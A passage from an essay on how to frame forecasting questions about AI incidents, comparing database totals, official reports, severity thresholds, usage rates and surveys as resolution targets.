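Forecasting questions need to specify whether they count incidents or reports, because people confuse the two. Globaia, which publishes a catalogue of AI failures, says the AIID has "over 5,000" entries, a figure that fits its number of reports but is several times its number of incidents. A fixed snapshot date matters even more for AIM, which gains almost 30 entries a day, so a resolver who checked its running total two weeks late would get an answer about 400 too high.

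Cancelling the question after a rule change frustrates forecasters, but otherwise they would have to guess what the editors might put in their next guide. The resolver should also have no stake in the outcome. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion market promised not to bet on it, apparently for that reason.

Forecasters could also make separate forecasts for different conditions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey of an expert panel, asked for forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress, to help isolate the extra risk from faster progress. A question about the AIID could similarly ask for one forecast if the database still has one editor at the end of 2027 and another if it has three. The difference would show how much of the expected total depends on staffing.

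### Which target to choose

| Target | How hard it is to manipulate | How soon it resolves | How closely it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database totals | Easy: anyone can submit old cases | Weeks or months after the year ends | Loosely |
| Officially reported events | Moderately hard: companies decide what to merge, but face fines for hiding cases | Usually a year or more, if officials publish a total | Closely for the harms the law covers |
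| Events above a severity threshold | Hard: deaths and large losses leave records | At once, or after years of litigation | Closely for disasters, not at all for smaller harms |
| Rates per use | Depends on who supplies the usage figures | Every few months for Waymo, never for most products | Closely for risk per use, not for total harm |
| Survey prevalence | Hard: nobody can choose the random sample's answers | Usually months after the interviews | Closely for common harms that victims notice |

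A trader who had bet that the AIID would pass 500 incidents could manipulate the total without lying, by searching foreign newspapers for genuine cases and submitting them. These submissions would improve the archive but make the forecast less useful as a measure of harm.

Official totals might never become public. In Metaculus's *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), 42 forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the government will maintain one at the start of 2030. Traders gave 83 per cent in Manifold's *Will the US implement AI incident reporting requirements by 2028?*, which allows regulators to keep many reports confidential. The two crowds and dates differ, but both forecasts can be right, since Congress or an agency could require reports without publishing a list. Official systems may also count near misses. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting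 Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. Under that definition, a company that trained its staff to notice close calls would report more incidents.

A severity threshold needs a stable scale. The MIT incident tracker rates the AIID's incidents on 13 kinds of harm, while the data behind the Lorenz analysis covered ten. A question about "severe" incidents in the tracker should therefore specify the version of the scale and the language model that applies it.

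Where they exist, rates and surveys are better forecasting targets for most purposes. A city deciding whether to admit more robotaxis needs a forecast of injuries per million miles, and a bank planning its fraud team needs to know how many customers will lose money to voice-cloning scams. But nobody publishes a usable rate for most AI products, and a new survey has no past results to forecast from.

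Database totals have the advantage of already existing. The AI Index series starts in 2012, and anyone can download the AIID's records and check the result. Totals also include harms that no law requires anyone to report and no survey covers, and editors can use a forecast of new records to plan how many people they will need to handle them. Above all, totals let forecasters learn from their mistakes. Someone who forecasts the AIID's total for 2027 will find out in about 16 months how far off the forecast was, whereas someone who gives an 80 per cent chance of an AI disaster before 2032 may wait five years for a single yes or no, which will reveal little about whether 80 per cent was right.
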